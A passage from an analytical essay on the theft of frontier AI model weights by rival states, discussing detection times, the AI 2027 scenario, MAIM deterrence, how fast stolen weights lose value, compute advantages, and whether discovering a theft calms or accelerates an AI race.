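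Most later events in the story depend on that alarm. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, whose first priority is to prevent another theft. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has already isolated much of its computing power. Both sides move military forces around Taiwan. Without the alarm, OpenBrain would have kept believing it was well ahead and would have kept the same defences for its next model.

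Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, expects the US government to learn of the theft within a month. Mandiant's median time to detect espionage is 122 days, four times as long, but the thieves in the scenario work quickly and make little effort to hide, so early discovery is plausible. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a second scenario, the theft of Agent-2 is "not subtle" and the White House again responds. *AI 2027* also allows for undetected theft. It assumes that Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and have sometimes stolen code, and it considers code theft much harder to detect than weight theft.

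Dean also reports a poll at AI security workshops, which found strong agreement that a state would steal a leading US model before 2030. If the theft stayed hidden, nobody could tell whether the forecast had come true.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more concerned with what states can see of each other's projects. They propose a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that seeks dominance through AI has to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, much as a nuclear power has to expect retaliation. This requires the rivals to know that the project exists and roughly how far it has got. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can often find this out, because a giant data centre is visible from space and one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also recommend inspections,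 so that states don't have to rely on spying alone.

One example of an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts by severity, puts stealing weights above spying on staff and level with covert sabotage of training. The proposal calls for each side's readiness to act to be common knowledge so that nobody misinterprets an attack. But a victim that hasn't discovered a theft can't interpret it at all. The thief also knows more than the victim. It has examined both countries' best models and can judge how close the victim is to dominance, while the victim may leave the thief's project alone because it thinks the project is nine months behind.

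Hendrycks and colleagues consider securing model weights against a superpower implausible. They estimate that it could take years and fear that it would drive away the foreign researchers US companies depend on. They would rather protect weights from terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, and have superpowers compete over chips and drones. A government that took this advice would plan as though its rival might already have the weights, so an undiscovered theft would mislead it much less. But it also couldn't count on a lead in models when deciding whether to slow down.

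One of their suggestions doesn't depend on detecting the theft. A developer could announce that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, meaning weaknesses it could exploit in a thief's copy. Even if the claim were false, the thief would have to worry about using the model for anything important.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticises *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that large state-backed AI projects may use AI to fix their own software flaws and become very hard to hack. MAIM, the deterrence scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, which the 2025 critique calls dangerously unstable. Defences that good would presumably keep out spies as well as saboteurs. Thefts would be rarer, but states would also know less about each other's progress and have fewer ways to respond short of war.

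### How long a stolen model stays valuable

Weights lose value as better models appear. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the trend held, the computing cost of matching a stolen model after m months would be

cost = original cost × 2^(−m/8)

A model that needed $100 million of computing would need $50 million after eight months and $12.5 million after two years, so a thief who waited that long would save far less than the victim spent. In the nine-month example, if the victim discovered the intrusion after 122 days, Mandiant's median, the thief would still have about five months before its own models caught up with the stolen one.

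This is a good reply for a single theft of a model used mainly as a product. It is weaker if the thief can keep using the same route to steal newer versions, or if the model speeds up research, since the thief keeps the results after the weights are out of date. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, so a thief with similar resources would make nine months of progress at the old speed in three months.

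That figure was invented for the scenario, but there is some evidence that the effect is real. In autumn 2026, METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI accounted for much of the change. Faster progress makes a current model more useful to steal, but it also shortens the time before a better one replaces it. The evidence so far doesn't show which effect is larger.

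### Computing power and know-how

A thief also needs chips to use the weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the US has ten times as much computing power as China, an advantage worth one to two years. If China stole the weights, it would match the quality of the US model for a while, but US developers could still run ten copies for every one that China ran, assuming both devoted the same share of their chips to the model.

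The number of copies a thief can run matters if the thief wants to automate research or serve a whole economy. It matters much less for studying the model's weaknesses or searching a few important programs for flaws, which a small number of copies could do. The thief also needs skilled staff. In the *AI 2027* scenario, DeepCent scrambles to run Agent-2 efficiently, while Russia steals algorithmic secrets but gains little because it has no comparable AI project.

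A lead in computing power is also easier to estimate than a lead in models, because a warehouse full of chips is harder to hide than a file. A developer that based its plans on a rival's chips would therefore be less exposed to an undiscovered theft than one that compared public models. Chips can still be smuggled or rented abroad, though, and estimates of how many months of lead they provide vary widely.

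### When knowing, or thinking one knows, makes things worse

The opposite mistake is to believe in a theft that never happened. In the earlier example, a rival's rapid progress raised the probability of theft only from 10% to 15%, so a government that retaliated on that evidence would be wrong 85% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumours alone can make a state fear that its rival is about to make a risky bid for dominance. A developer that wrongly believed its weights had been stolen would also be less willing to slow down, because it would think it had lost its lead. Kumari reports that President Trump already says "whoever wins AI wins" and argues that the United States must not lose its lead.

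Discovering a real theft can also speed up the race. The theft in *AI 2027* leads to sabotage and a military standoff because the Americans know about it. A government that didn't know would have no reason to retaliate, and a developer that felt safe might be more willing to delay its next model. Someone who fears a reckless race more than a Chinese lead could therefore think an undetected theft less harmful than a detected one, at least for a while.

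That advantage lasts only until the theft is discovered. If the government found out a year later, it would learn both that a rival had the model and that its own decision to slow down had relied on a lead it didn't have. It might react more sharply than it would have in the first week. But early discovery doesn't force anyone to retaliate. A developer could tell its government in confidence, close the route the thieves used and correct its estimate of the lead, and the government could decide not to respond publicly.
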